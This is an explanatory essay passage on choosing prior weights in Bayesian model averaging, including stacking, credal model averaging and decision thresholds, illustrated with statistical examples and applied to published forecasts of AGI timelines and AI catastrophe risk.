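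With n observations, each extra parameter then penalizes a model by a factor of about √n, which is 10 here. The same penalty appears in the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), a common formula for comparing models. Vagueness still carries a penalty, but its size now depends on the number of observations rather than on the analyst's choice.

The analyst still has to decide what counts as one observation. LaMont and Wiggins (2016), in *The Lindley paradox*, point out that averaging the data in pairs halves n without changing the overall mean or its standard error. For the thermometer, pairing would cut the BIC penalty from 10 to 7.1 and M0's weight from 31% to 24%.

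In regressions, analysts often use a g-prior, in which a single number g sets the width of the priors for all the coefficients. The prior is worth n/g observations, so g = n gives the unit information width. A mixture of g-priors leaves g open and averages over a probability distribution for it. One popular mixture, the hyper-g prior, usually has the density

π(g) = ½ (1 + g)^(−3/2)

For the thermometer, t = 100 degrees corresponds to g = 1,000,000, and the hyper-g prior puts only 0.1% probability on larger values. Extremely wide priors therefore hardly affect the marginal likelihood, which comes mostly from widths that suit the data.

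Intrinsic and fractional Bayes factors let the analyst start from a completely flat prior. The analyst uses a small part of the data, called a training sample, to turn the flat prior into a proper one, and compares the models on the rest. In the thermometer example, one reading is enough, but the result depends on which reading is used. M0's weight is 31% if the training reading was 0 degrees and 76% if it was 2 degrees. To avoid relying on a single choice, an intrinsic Bayes factor averages over the possible training samples, while a fractional one uses a small fraction of the information in every reading.

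With equal prior weights, the hundred readings give these results:

| Rule | M0's posterior weight |
|---|---|
| Unit information prior (t = 1 degree) | 31% |
| g = √n (t = 0.32 degrees) | 16% |
| Empirical Bayes, the width that best fits the data (t = 0.23 degrees) | 15% |
| Hyper-g prior | 22% |
| Intrinsic Bayes factor, for readings with a typical spread | about 39% |
| Fractional Bayes factor, using 1/100 of each reading | 31% |

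All of these rules favor M1, whereas hand-picked widths from 1 to 100 degrees gave M0 between 31% and 98%. But the highest figure in the table is more than twice the lowest, so the choice of rule partly determines the answer. Some rules also have known faults. LaMont and Wiggins object that empirical Bayes uses the data twice, first to set the prior and then to judge the model.

### Which rule predicts best

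Eicher, Papageorgiou and Raftery (2009), in *Default Priors and Predictive Performance in Bayesian Model Averaging*, chose between rules by testing their predictions. They tried 12 parameter priors on the 41-variable growth data that Ley and Steel also used. With equal weights on all the equations, the number of variables with a better than even chance of belonging in the equation ranged from 7 to 22, depending on the parameter prior. With prior weights that set the expected number of variables at seven, it ranged from 3 to 10.

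They then split the countries at random 400 times, each time fitting the models to 80% of the countries and predicting growth in the rest. The unit information prior with equal model weights had a lower squared error than each rival in 55% to 71% of the splits. It also beat them in 53% to 69% of the splits on the continuous ranked probability score, which assesses the whole forecast distribution.

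On the log score, however, four of the rivals did better, and one of them, the g = √n rule, won 62% of the splits. Eicher and colleagues discount this result because a few outliers can dominate the log score, and the growth data contain several. That seems reasonable for economic growth, but someone forecasting catastrophes might want a score that penalizes bad forecasts of extreme events, and would then choose a different prior.

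They also tested the priors on artificial data, where they knew which variables mattered. When 20 of 40 variables mattered and there were 100 observations, the unit information prior gave 19 of the 20 a probability above 50%. The other priors did so for between 3 and 17.

Eicher and colleagues recommended the unit information prior with equal model weights as a reasonable default. In a later comparison, Porwal and Raftery reported that the three best parameter priors were g = √n, empirical Bayes and hyper-g. Raftery co-wrote both studies, and the recommendation changed as the tests covered more cases. The test is a good way to choose a prior for data like the test data, but it requires outcomes to hold out.

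### Tying a model's prior weight to its parameter prior

Widening the prior for each coefficient by some factor has about the same effect as dividing the prior odds for each extra variable by that factor. Eicher and colleagues use this trade-off to calculate how close the two teams' agreement was, which Ley and Steel had called a fluke. The two teams' priors would have offset each other exactly if one team had expected 7.03 variables, and it had expected 7.

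Dellaportas, Forster and Ntzoufras (2012), in *Joint Specification of Model Space and Parameter Space Prior Distributions*, propose making the two effects cancel on purpose. They set a model's prior weight as

prior weight ∝ p × cᵈ

where d is the number of parameters, c is the width of their prior relative to a unit information prior, and p is a baseline weight, usually the same for every model. When the prior is wide, the marginal likelihood shrinks in proportion to 1/cᵈ, so c drops out of the posterior weight.

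For the thermometer, the rule gives M0 a prior weight of about 1% when t = 100 and about 9% when t = 10. M0's posterior weight is 31% in both cases, so the engineer can choose a width that gives sensible estimates of the bias without worrying about how the width affects the posterior weights.

But the engineer now begins 99% sure of M1 only because M1 is so vague. Dellaportas and colleagues admit that giving more prior weight to models with less certain parameters may seem alien. They defend the rule by its effect on parameter values near the center of the prior. Under the rule, "M1 is true and the bias is less than 0.1 degrees" starts out 8% as probable as M0, whether t is 10 or 100. With equal prior weights, it would be ten times less probable at t = 100 than at t = 10.

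The rule assumes that data will arrive and impose the penalty it is meant to cancel. Take the earlier invented example in which Model F fixes the risk of each deployment of a dangerous AI system at 1%, and Model V gives that risk a uniform prior. Suppose the two models start with equal weights when V's prior runs from 0 to 10%. By the same logic, V should get odds of 10 to 1, a weight of 91%, when its prior runs from 0 to 100%. After 20 safe deployments, V's weight is 34% with the narrow prior and 37% with the wide one, so the adjustment has worked. (Without it, the wide prior left V with 5.5%.)

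Before any deployment, however, the likelihood is flat, so the adjustment has no penalty to cancel. The averaged risk is 3.0% with the narrow prior and 45.5% with the wide one. Equal weights gave 25.5% with the wide prior, so the adjustment makes the problem worse when there are no data.

### Equal weights and penalties for complexity

Across many regressions, equal prior weights amount to a strong assumption about how many variables matter. Porwal and Raftery note that equal weights imply an expected model size of half the candidate variables. For one of their data sets, on housing in Boston, with 103 candidates, this means a 95% prior probability that between 42 and 61 variables belong in the equation.

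One alternative, a beta-binomial prior, can divide the weight equally among the possible numbers of variables and then equally among the equations of each size. With ten candidate variables, the equation that contains none of them gets a weight of 1/11, or 9%, instead of the 1/1,024, or 0.1%, it gets when all equations have equal weight. The analyst has to decide whether to give equal weight to each equation or to each size.

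Complexity priors penalize each additional variable directly. In one version, each added variable divides a model's prior weight by the square of the number of candidate variables. With 41 candidates, an analyst using this version starts 98% confident that none of them matters. Such a strong penalty quickly eliminates irrelevant variables but makes relevant ones harder to detect. In simulations that Porwal and Raftery modeled on 14 real data sets, beta-binomial priors did best on average, ahead of equal weights, and complexity priors did relatively poorly.

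A complexity penalty on models of AI catastrophe would also require agreement about what to count. Regression analysts agree on how to count variables, but people can count the parts of a catastrophe model differently. Someone who thinks catastrophe unlikely can list everything that would have to go wrong and reduce the model's weight for each step, while someone who thinks it likely can do the same to the reassuring models by listing everything that developers and governments would have to get right.

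### Too much confidence from plenty of data

With plenty of data, prior weights usually stop mattering. But if every model in the set is wrong, the posterior weights may still be misleading, because they can move close to 0 or 1 without good reason.

Yang and Zhu (2018), in *The good, the bad, and the ugly*, demonstrate this with a fair coin. One model gives heads a probability of 40% and the other gives it 60%, so the two are equally wrong, and each has a prior weight of one half. Every head multiplies the odds for the 60% model by 1.5, and every tail divides them by 1.5. In 1,000 tosses the numbers of heads and tails typically differ by about 32, which gives odds of 1.5³², or about 430,000 to 1, in favor of one of the models.

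The posterior weight stays between 1% and 99% only if the number of heads is within five of half the tosses. The chance of this is 27% for 1,000 tosses, 2.8% for 100,000 and 0.9% for a million. After a million tosses, the analyst will almost certainly be more than 99% confident in one of the models, and each model is equally likely to be the one favoured.

If one model is closer to the truth, it eventually gets nearly all the weight, though the analyst may first become confident in the other. Yang and Zhu replace the 40% model with a 42% model. After 1,000 tosses of a fair coin, the 60% model still gets a weight above 99% in 14.8% of data sets. The chance of this error stays above 1% for more than 11,000 tosses.

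They were mainly concerned with evolutionary trees in practice. Biologists often calculate probabilities near 100% for a tree, yet can get a conflicting tree from the same data by changing their assumptions about how genes evolve. Results can be even worse with larger sets of models. *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (2014) describes a result by Grünwald and Langford in which most of the posterior weight stays on bad models forever, although which bad model holds it keeps changing.

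Oelrich, Ding and colleagues (2020), in *When are Bayesian model probabilities overconfident?*, found the problem in published research. A well-known study of the economy by Smets and Wouters had compared a base model with eight variants, and one variant got a posterior probability of 0.99. Oelrich and colleagues created 1,000 alternative data sets by resampling blocks of the original time series. A model got a probability above 0.99 in only 35% of these data sets, and five different models did so at least once. Smets and Wouters had continued their analysis with the base model, which had a probability of 0.01.

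The same team reanalyzed brain scans of 25 people listening to speech. The original study had given a probability of 1.00 to the hypothesis that the sound signal enters the network through one region. When the team resampled the participants, they sometimes found conclusive evidence for a different region, and intermediate results were rare.

Oelrich and colleagues prove that, for regressions, the Bayes factor varies most from sample to sample when the models approximate the truth in very different ways. It also varies more when the models are flexible and share few parameters, or when they understate the randomness in the data. Rival accounts of AI catastrophe differ greatly from each other, and all are probably wrong in some respects. So even if a large body of relevant data arrived, a posterior weight of 99% on one account would deserve some suspicion.

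### Stacking

Stacking avoids asking which model is true. Yao, Vehtari and colleagues (2017), in *Using stacking to average Bayesian predictive distributions*, describe a version for full probability forecasts:

1. Leave out one observation, fit every model to the rest, and record the probability that each model gives to the missing observation.
2. Repeat this for every observation.
3. Find the weights that give the combined forecasts the best average score on the missing observations. No weight can be negative, and they must sum to 1.
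4. Fit each model to all the data and average the forecasts using these weights.

With the log score, the third step means choosing the weights wₖ that maximize

Σᵢ ln(Σₖ wₖ p(yᵢ | y₋ᵢ, Mₖ))

where yᵢ is the missing observation and y₋ᵢ stands for all the others. The formula contains no prior weights. The width of a parameter prior matters little if the sample is reasonably large, because each model has already learned from the other observations.

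Suppose the coin lands heads 510 times in 1,000 tosses. Bayesian model averaging gives the 60% model a weight of 99.97% and forecasts heads with a probability of 60%. Stacking gives the 60% model a weight of 55% and the other model 45%, for a forecast of 51%. The 55% is the share that makes the combined forecast work best, not the probability that the model is true, since neither model is. Stacking cannot fix every bad set of models. If the coin landed heads 70% of the time, the best forecast stacking could produce would still be 60%.

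Stacking suits sets that contain no true model. As data accumulate, Bayesian model averaging usually settles on the single model closest to the truth, even if a mixture would predict better. Yao and colleagues simulated measurements from a bell curve centered on 3.4, with candidate curves centered on each whole number from 1 to 8. Averaging converged on the curve at 3, while stacking used a combination and got better log scores except in very small samples. *A Bayes interpretation of stacking for M-complete and M-open settings* (2016) proves that, under some conditions, scoring models on left-out observations, as stacking does, is the best strategy by Bayesian standards in large samples when the true model is not in the set.

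Stacking also solves the problem of how to count models. If 15 measurements average exactly 3.4, the data favor the curve at 3 over the curve at 4 by a factor of 4.5. Five identical copies of the curve at 4 would together outweigh the curve at 3 if all six curves had equal prior weights. Yao and colleagues added such copies and found that Bayesian model averaging got worse, while stacking did not change. Splitting Model C into ten variants would not change the stacked weights either, provided there were outcomes to score the variants on.

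Averaging should have the advantage when the true model is in the set, but that depends on good parameter priors. In one of Yao and colleagues' simulations, the set contained the true regression, and stacking found it in large samples, but averaging did not because of the priors on the coefficients. In small samples, stacking's weights become unstable because the scores on left-out observations are noisy. Yao and colleagues found their usual shortcut for calculating those scores unreliable with fewer than about five observations per parameter.

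### Outcomes that nobody has observed

For AI catastrophe, standard parameter priors leave out the most important choice, which is where to center the prior. A unit information prior specifies only the width. In a regression, the analyst can center it on zero, meaning no effect, or on the estimate from the data. No such estimate exists for the chance that a dangerous AI system causes a catastrophe, so the center of the prior is itself the forecast. A prior worth one observation could be centered on 1% or on 50%. After 20 safe deployments, the estimates would be 0.05% and 2.4%, still about 50 times apart.

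Stacking goes wrong in a different way. The only outcomes available are years without a catastrophe, and Model A gave every one of those years a higher probability than B or C did, so the score is highest when A gets all the weight, whether after one quiet year or ten. The stacked risk would be 1%, however plausible anyone finds B and C. By contrast, ten quiet years barely moved the weights under Bayesian model averaging. If someone added a fourth model in which catastrophe is impossible, stacking would give it all the weight and the estimated risk would be zero.

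To get useful weights from stacking, an analyst would have to score the models on more frequent events, such as smaller AI accidents, and assume that the scores also apply to catastrophe. Weighting models by the track records of the forecasters who favor them requires a similar assumption. Suppose that A and C both make predictions about accidents, and stacking gives A a weight of 30% and C a weight of 70%. With those weights, the risk of catastrophe is 35.3%. An analyst who thinks that accidents provide no evidence about catastrophe and considers A 95% likely to be right would report 3.5%. More accident data would make the 70% weight more precise but would not show whether it applies to catastrophe.

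## The view that a range should replace the single average

An analyst who cannot justify one set of weights can calculate the average for every set that seems admissible and report the lowest and highest results instead of a single average. The admitted weights form a credal set, which is a set of probability distributions used in place of a single one.

Suppose an analyst of Models A, B and C will say only that each should get a weight of at least 5%. The average is lowest, at 3.9%, when A gets 90% and the others get 5% each. It is highest, at 45.6%, when C gets 90%. Evidence twice as likely under C as under A or B, as in the earlier example, changes the range to 6.1%–47.7%. Both ends rise but stay about 42 points apart, so readers can see that the evidence has settled very little. An equal-weight average would rise from 20.3% to 27.8% without showing them this.

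Corani and Zaffalon (2008) argue in *Credal Model Averaging* that a single set of weights, even equal weights, can express only indifference between the models, and that an analyst needs a credal set to express ignorance. Someone with equal weights on A and C should accept an even bet on which is true, but someone with no idea how plausible the models are has no particular reason to accept it.

### How credal model averaging works

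Corani and Zaffalon developed the method for classification, in which a computer assigns each case to one of several categories, such as a patient to a diagnosis. As in the growth regressions, each model uses a different selection of the possible explanatory variables, and equal weights on all the models give each variable a 50% prior chance of belonging. Corani and Zaffalon instead let each variable's chance take any value from 0.001% to 99.999%. The method then has three steps:

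1. Update every admitted set of prior weights by Bayes's theorem. Each gives its own averaged probability for each category.
2. If the same category is the most probable under all of them, return that category.
3. Otherwise, flag the case as prior-dependent, and drop only those categories that some other category beats under every admitted set of weights.

The computer only has to check the weights at the two ends of each interval, because the ratio between two categories' probabilities moves in a single direction as one variable's chance rises.

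The intervals have to stop some distance short of 0% and 100%. If an analyst allowed every weight on Model C strictly between those limits, the posterior weights would fill the same range after any evidence, because for any Bayes factor some prior weight is small enough to cancel it. Corani and Zaffalon point out that nobody could learn from data in such a state of ignorance.

### Accuracy on the flagged cases

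Corani and Zaffalon tested the method on 31 public data sets. It returned a single category in about three-quarters of cases and flagged the rest by returning several. Ordinary Bayesian model averaging was right 86.2% of the time on the single-category cases and 54.7% of the time on the flagged ones, and it was less accurate on the flagged cases in every data set that had any. In data sets with three or more categories, the method kept an average of 35% of them for a flagged case, and the right one was among them 90% of the time.

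The difficulty of the flagged cases may explain some of the drop in accuracy, but it does not seem to explain all of it. If two categories are almost equally probable, a small change in the weights can reverse their order, and any method will often choose wrongly. In a set of 1,000 German credit records, Corani and Zaffalon compared flagged and unflagged cases to which ordinary averaging gave similar confidence. The method flagged every case where that confidence was below 55% and some where it was above 80%. At each level, ordinary averaging did worse on the flagged cases.

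In *Credal Model Averaging for classification*, Corani and Mignatti (2014) used the method to predict where Alpine marmots dig burrows. They divided part of an Italian valley into 9,429 cells, used six variables such as altitude and slope, and asked three experts how likely each variable was to matter. For slope, one expert answered 50%, another 70% to 95%, and the third 5% to 10%. The midpoint of these answers is 50%, the same figure the analysts would have used if all three experts had said the chances were even. Corani and Mignatti instead allowed every value from 5% to 95%, which kept the disagreement in the analysis.

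With all the cells included, this disagreement did not affect the result for slope, which had a posterior probability of 1.00 throughout the range. The experts' opinions made more difference for the curvature of the ground. The posterior probability that curvature matters ranged from 0 to 39% when the researchers allowed prior probabilities from 5% to 95% for every variable, but only from 0 to 3% when they used the experts' narrower limits.

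In smaller samples, ordinary averaging was right more than 90% of the time on unflagged cells and about 60% of the time on flagged ones, where guessing would score 50%. The 90% figure is less impressive than it looks because about 95% of all cells had no burrow, so always answering "no" would also do well. In one version of the test, only 2% to 8% of cells were flagged, so avoiding the unreliable answers meant giving up few answers overall.

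Researchers can flag an answer as prior-dependent without any outcome data, though they need outcomes to measure how unreliable flagged answers are. An analyst whose average runs from 3.9% to 45.6%, depending on the prior weights, can already tell that the answer to whether the risk of AI catastrophe exceeds 10% depends on those weights.

### Models that give only a range

Sometimes even a single model yields more than one answer. Giacomini and colleagues, who studied when data can update prior weights, extend averaging to such models. Their main example is whether output falls when a central bank unexpectedly raises interest rates. They used quarterly data from 1965 to 2005 on the US federal funds rate, output growth and inflation.

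A strict model assumes that neither output nor prices react to the rate rise within the same quarter, and it gives a single estimate of the effect. A looser model drops the assumption about prices, and the data then confine the effect only to a range. An ordinary Bayesian would spread a prior over that range, but no amount of data would revise this part of the prior. Giacomini and colleagues therefore admit every prior over the range. If w is the weight on the strict model, the averaged estimate runs from one end to the other of

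w × (strict estimate) + (1 − w) × [low end, high end]

For the total effect on output after ten quarters, the strict model's estimate is −0.68 and the looser model's range is −0.83 to 0.27. With equal weights, the averaged range is −0.76 to −0.21. The looser model's range includes both a rise and a fall in output, and Giacomini and colleagues say reporting only that range may appear "excessively agnostic". Averaging halves the width of the range, but the narrowing comes entirely from the weight on the strict model, even though the evidence cannot distinguish the two models.

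The same formula works for AI catastrophe. Suppose the proponents of Model C cannot defend exactly 50% and claim only that the risk is between 20% and 70%. With a weight of 90% on A and 10% on C, the averaged risk is between 2.9% and 7.9%.

Giacomini and colleagues still require an exact prior weight for each model. They acknowledge that this treats the two kinds of uncertainty differently, even though data can revise neither the weights of indistinguishable models nor the prior inside the looser model.

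### The weight that a conclusion needs

Readers can avoid choosing an exact weight by turning the question around and asking how much weight the strict model needs before the whole averaged range lies below zero. After ten quarters, the high end is below zero if

w × (−0.68) + (1 − w) × 0.27 < 0

which requires a weight above 0.28. Giacomini and colleagues report the same threshold, 0.28, for the effect after three quarters.

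The threshold depends on the rival model. A third model assumes only that the rate rise does not increase inflation or lower interest rates in the same quarter or the next. Against this model, the strict model needs a prior weight above 0.83. An economist who gives the strict model a weight of 0.60 can therefore conclude that output falls if the only alternative is the looser model, but not if it is the third model.

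Passing the threshold also supports a conclusion only about the average effect. With equal weights on the strict and looser models, the probability that output is lower after ten quarters could still be anywhere from 62% to 99%.

For AI, the question is often whether a precaution is worth its cost. Suppose a catastrophe would cost 100 units, and a precaution costs 5 units and halves the risk. The precaution is worth taking if the risk is above 10%. With only Models A and C, the average risk is above 10% if C's weight is above about 18%, by the skeptic's formula for working backward from an average to the weights. Publishing this threshold makes the formula useful to people who disagree with the analyst.

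For this decision, a disagreement about how much weight to give C matters only if the weights fall on opposite sides of 18%. Someone who gives C 25% and someone who gives it 90% have averages of 13% and 45%, but both should support the precaution. Two people who give it 2% and 15% have averages of 2% and 8%, and both should oppose it.

With Model B included, the condition is that C's weight exceeds 22.5% of A's. B's weight doesn't matter, because its estimate is exactly 10%. The two analysts from the earlier example are still on opposite sides, since one gives C about 6% of A's weight and the other gives it 16 times A's weight.

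If C gives a range of 20% to 70%, the average of A and C alone is also a range. That whole range is above 10% if C's weight is more than 47%, and below 10% if C's weight is less than 13%. Between those weights, the decision depends on which value in C's range is correct.

### Pricing hurricane insurance

People on opposite sides of a threshold still need a way to act. *Making confident decisions with model ensembles* (Roussos, Bradley and Frigg, 2021) proposes one for insurers who cover hurricane damage in the United States. The firm Risk Management Solutions predicts how often hurricanes will strike by combining 13 models, some of which contradict each other. One group of models allows for a return to the quiet conditions of the 1970s and 1980s, while another is based on the view that volcanic aerosols were the main cause of that quiet period and predicts no return.

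The firm averages the models' results, using weights based on past predictions. Roussos and colleagues object that the average hides the spread of the results and that the record is too short to support the weights. The standard database contains about 300 storms, only a third of them major. The UK regulator requires insurers to limit their risk of ruin to once in 200 years, but at most 120 years of data are usable. Insurers told the researchers that they sometimes multiply the average by a safety factor, but they have no principled way to choose it.

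The proposed alternative is the confidence approach, which builds on work by Brian Hill:

1. Start with the best model's probability and add the other models one by one to form wider and wider intervals. The insurer can be more confident in a wider interval.
2. Group the intervals into levels, such as low, medium and high confidence.
3. Decide how much is at stake. A more important decision requires more confidence, and a more cautious insurer requires high confidence for more of its decisions.
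4. Take the narrowest interval at the required level, and choose the option whose worst result within that interval is best.

Roussos and colleagues illustrate this with ten invented models of the chance that a hurricane strikes Fort Lauderdale in 2021. The best model's estimate is 0.70%, and the others range from 0.61% to 0.92%. A contract pays $100,000 if the hurricane strikes, and the insurer must hold $100,000 in capital at a cost of 5% a year. The minimum premium is therefore $5,000 plus the expected payout. The last column shows the premium if 20 contracts share the cost of the capital.

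| Basis for the premium | Probability used | One contract | One of 20 contracts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted average | 0.72% | $5,720 | $970 |
| Medium confidence | 0.76% | $5,760 | $1,010 |
| High confidence | 0.91% | $5,910 | $1,160 |
| Average doubled for safety | 1.44% | $6,440 | $1,690 |

The insurer in the example requires medium confidence. Its premium is slightly above the one based on the average but well below the one based on doubling, which uses a higher probability than any of the ten models gives.

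The models in this example differ by a factor of at most 1.5, whereas A and C differ by a factor of 50. Someone who trusts A most would have intervals of 1%, then 1% to 10%, then 1% to 50%. Someone who trusts C most would start at 50% but end with the same widest interval. If the stakes require high confidence, both must plan for a risk of 50%, so they no longer need to agree on which model is best. But C then determines the decision even if everyone considers it very unlikely, and adding a model with an estimate of 90% would change the decision again. The decision therefore depends less on the weights and more on which models are included.

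Roussos and colleagues also consider a worse case, which seems closer to that of AI. If nobody can score the models, identify the best one or defend a statistical treatment of the whole group, the insurer can use only the full range of the models' estimates. Some climate scientists take this view of global climate models. Even the full range deserves only low confidence in this case, because all the models may omit the same possibilities. A high-stakes decision would require a wider interval, in the extreme from 0 to 100%. An insurer who planned for a probability of 100% could not sell the policy at any sensible price.

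### Objections to ranges

Anyone who uses a range has to decide how wide to make it. Bradley (2024), in *Catastrophe insurance decision making when the science is uncertain*, observes that this problem arises for every decision rule based on a set of probabilities, and that theorists have paid it surprisingly little attention. They have mostly not settled whether the size of the set should reflect the evidence or the decision-maker's attitude.

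The choice of limits can determine whether evidence appears to matter. Suppose the analyst considers only A and C, and evidence arrives that is 20 times as likely under C. If the prior weights on C run from 5% to 95%, the evidence moves the range of averages from 3.5% to 47.6% up to 26% to 49.9%, and the precaution becomes worth taking at every admitted weight. If the weights run from 0.001% to 99.999%, the range is 1.0% to 50.0% both before and after the evidence. The marmot and classification studies used these two pairs of limits, and both described the result as close to ignorance.

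Supporters of ranges reply that analysts can base the limits on expert opinion, as Corani and Mignatti did, and that the range narrows as data accumulate. Moral Callejón's *Learning with imprecise probabilities as model selection and averaging* also uses the observations to help reduce the admitted set itself. Neither kind of narrowing will make much difference for AI catastrophe while the data barely bear on the models. Expert limits could help only if the experts agree more closely than they did about slope. The better reply is that an analyst may not need precise limits, because defending the claim that C deserves a weight above 18% is enough to justify the precaution.

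A range from 1% to 50% may also fail to settle whether a precaution is worth taking. The decision is the same at every weight if the precaution is worthwhile at a 1% risk or requires a risk above 50%, but many real proposals fall between these. Corani and Mignatti defend inconclusive answers by comparing two doctors classifying patients as healthy or ill. One guesses at random and the other always answers "healthy or ill". If naming both possibilities earns half credit, the two doctors have the same average score, but the second doctor's score never varies, so a hospital that dislikes risk should prefer the second. Zaffalon, Corani and Mauá (2012), in *Evaluating credal classifiers by utility-discounted predictive accuracy*, likewise conclude that the value of such an answer depends partly on the decision-maker's aversion to risk.

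This defense works best when the hospital can order another test. A government that waits for better evidence about AI is choosing to go without the precaution in the meantime and to accept the risk. In the coherence argument for a single number, an analyst without one can be led into a set of bets that is certain to lose. An analyst with a range can avoid this by buying bets only at prices justified by the low end and selling only at prices justified by the high end. But that analyst will refuse many bets, and a government has no similar option because it must either act or wait.

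Sooner or later, then, someone has to get a decision out of the range. Wang, Cuzzolin and colleagues (2025), in *Credal Wrapper of Model Averaging for Uncertainty Estimation in Classification*, calculate upper and lower probabilities and then derive a single prediction from them. Bradley describes a rule for decisions that takes a weighted average of the worst and best expected results, with the weight on the worst representing pessimism. For the precaution against AI catastrophe, a pessimism of α gives the same answer as an average risk of

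α × 50% + (1 − α) × 1%

which is the ordinary average with a weight of α on Model C. The decision-maker should take the precaution if α is above 18%, so the number that nobody could justify as a weight has returned as a degree of pessimism.

Roussos and colleagues can reply that caution is an attitude, not a claim about how AI will develop. They expect a decision-maker's caution to stay the same from one decision to the next, so others can check it. If a government plans for the worst credible flood or epidemic, its critics can ask why it is less cautious about AI. They could not use those plans to check whether 18% is the right weight for Model C.

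## How published AI forecasts have weighted rival models

AI forecasters have mostly reported a single average across models rather than a range, and have chosen the weights themselves. For each forecast, a reader can ask which models it combines, who set the weights, whether data changed them, and how much the result would change under other weights.

Some of these forecasts are about when artificial general intelligence (AGI) will arrive, and others are about whether AI will cause a catastrophe. These are separate questions, since someone can expect AGI within five years and still think it will probably be safe. Forecasts of when AGI will arrive can also draw on the years since 1956 in which researchers have tried and failed to build it, but there is no comparable record of what happens after they succeed.

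### Sixty-four years without AGI

*Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines* (Davidson, 2021), written for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), is a rare example of a forecast with formally updated weights. It estimates the chance of AGI by the end of 2036. Davidson defined AGI as computer programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. He asked what a person could reasonably believe if they had gone into isolation in 1956 and heard each year only how much labor and computing power was going into AI and that AGI had not arrived.

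In the simplest version, each year is a trial that might produce AGI. The analyst chooses the probability of success in the first year, 1/γ, and every failure then lowers the estimate for the next. Under Davidson's usual setting for how quickly it falls, the probability of no AGI in the first n years is

(γ − 1) / (γ − 1 + n)

A uniform prior over the yearly chance of success makes the first-year probability 50% and gives a 20% chance of AGI by 2036. Davidson rejects this prior because nobody in 1956 should have thought AGI had a 50% chance of arriving within a year. After comparing AGI with other ambitious technologies, he prefers a first-year probability between 1/1,000 and 1/100. His central choice, 1/300, gives a 4% chance of AGI by 2036.

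He was unsure which value was right, so he also put weights on several values and updated them by Bayes's theorem. In one of his examples, three values start with equal weights:

| First-year probability | Weight in 1956 | Probability of no AGI by 2020 | Weight in 2020 | Chance of AGI by 2036 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/10 | 33% | 12% | 7.4% | 18% |
| 1/100 | 33% | 61% | 36% | 8.9% |
| 1/1,000 | 33% | 94% | 56% | 1.5% |

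The average forecast is 9.5% with the starting weights and 5.4% with updating. The data clearly count against the most optimistic model, 1/10, because the long failure was 7.6 times as probable under the 1/1,000 model. But Davidson never found 1/10 plausible. The Bayes factor between the two ends of his preferred range is only 1.5, so updating changes equal weights to 39% and 61% and lowers the forecast from 5.2% to 4.4%.

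Changing the starting weights on those two models affects the forecast more than the data do. After sixty-four years of failure, an analyst who began with 90% on the 1/100 model would move from 8.2% to 7.8%, and one who began with 10% on it would move from 2.2% to 2.0%. Their forecasts would still be about six points apart.

Davidson similarly argues that the failure to build AGI so far rules out great confidence that it is near but cannot justify a very low probability. Anyone whose probability is well below 5% must either have expected, before the research began, that AGI would take hundreds or thousands of years, or be relying on evidence he left out.

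### Counting years, researchers or computing power

A larger disagreement is over what counts as a trial. Besides calendar years, Davidson tried counting percentage increases in total researcher-years and in the computing power used for the largest AI systems as trials. Both were growing quickly, so the years to 2036 would contain many more trials. His central estimates were 4% for calendar years, 8% for researcher-years and 15% for computing power.

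For his overall forecast, he gave each of these three models a starting weight of 30% and put the other 10% on AGI being impossible. He then updated on the absence of AGI by 2020 and got about 8%. He also published a low and a high version, and says he set the weights in all three versions "using intuition".

| | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on calendar years | 50% | 30% | 10% |
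| Weight on researcher-years | 30% | 30% | 40% |
| Weight on computing power | 0% | 30% | 40% |
| Weight on AGI being impossible | 20% | 10% | 10% |
| Chance of AGI by 2036 | 1% | 8% | 18% |
| Chance of AGI by 2100 | 5% | 20% | 35% |

These columns also differ in their first-year probabilities, start dates and growth forecasts, so the weights do not explain the whole gap from 1% to 18%. In the low version, the update barely changed the weights. The models with positive weight assigned probabilities of 94%, 90% and 100% to the failure to reach AGI, so starting weights of 50%, 30% and 20% became about 50%, 29% and 21%.

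The computing-power estimate is itself an equally weighted average of four versions, which range from 11% to 22%. Two of them borrow from Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report on biological anchors, also for Open Philanthropy, which used facts about brains and evolution to guess how much computation it would take to train a transformative AI system. Cotra put 65% of her weight on three anchors based on neural networks, 10% on the information in the genome, 10% on the computation done by evolution and 5% on the computation a brain does between birth and adulthood. She left 10% for the possibility that all of these were too low. She chose the weights by her own judgment and did not change them through any formal update. Her median date for transformative AI was about 2050, and by 2022 she had moved it to about 2040.

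When some prior weight goes to AGI being impossible, a very optimistic rival model can lower the averaged probability that AGI ever arrives. Suppose impossibility starts with 20% of the weight and a single model gets the rest. If that model's first-year probability of AGI is 1/300, the weight on impossibility rises to 23% by 2020. If it is 1/10, the weight rises to 67%, because the model made AGI likely well before 2020 and AGI did not arrive. The averaged forecast for AGI by 2036 is then 5.9%, lower than the 6.3% that results from a first-year probability of 1/100. Similarly, a very vague prior for AI risk can lower the averaged risk after some safe deployments.

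Davidson considers that jump to 67% implausible and takes it as a strong reason to prefer first-year probabilities below 1/20. This is sensible, but it means that he chose some inputs partly because they gave outputs he found plausible. He openly describes going back and forth between the two until they agree. Adjusting the inputs this way makes it harder to treat the starting weights as what someone would have believed in 1956. He also warns that those weights must not already reflect the failure to build AGI, or the same evidence would count twice. Anyone setting them in 2021 therefore has to imagine not knowing about that failure.

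One academic reviewer of the report was uncomfortable with using a single probability distribution, since it cannot distinguish a coin known to be fair from a coin one knows nothing about. This is the argument for a credal set, and Davidson's low and high versions partly address it.

Since then, more years have passed without AGI by his definition. Davidson had calculated that a failure to reach it by 2025 would lower his probability of AGI by 2036 from 8.0% to 4.6%. Much of this drop comes from having less time left, rather than from learning from the failures. In the calendar-year model with a first-year probability of 1/300, the chance falls from 4.2% to 2.9%, almost entirely because 11 years are left instead of 16. Davidson also deliberately excluded what AI systems can do, so the calculation treats the years from 2020 to 2025 only as five more failures, and the systems' rapid improvement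 in those years does not affect the result. He meant his figure as a starting point for people who would then add that evidence, and on its own it is now a poor guide to the date of AGI.

### Three shapes for a growth curve

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, used the evidence that Davidson left out. Its April 2025 model accompanied *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI becomes superintelligent within a few years. The model, described in the group's *Timelines Forecast* (2025), forecasts when a leading company will have a superhuman coder, an AI system that can do any coding task that the company's best engineer does, much faster and more cheaply. A superhuman coder is a narrower milestone than AGI, and the model does not forecast catastrophe.

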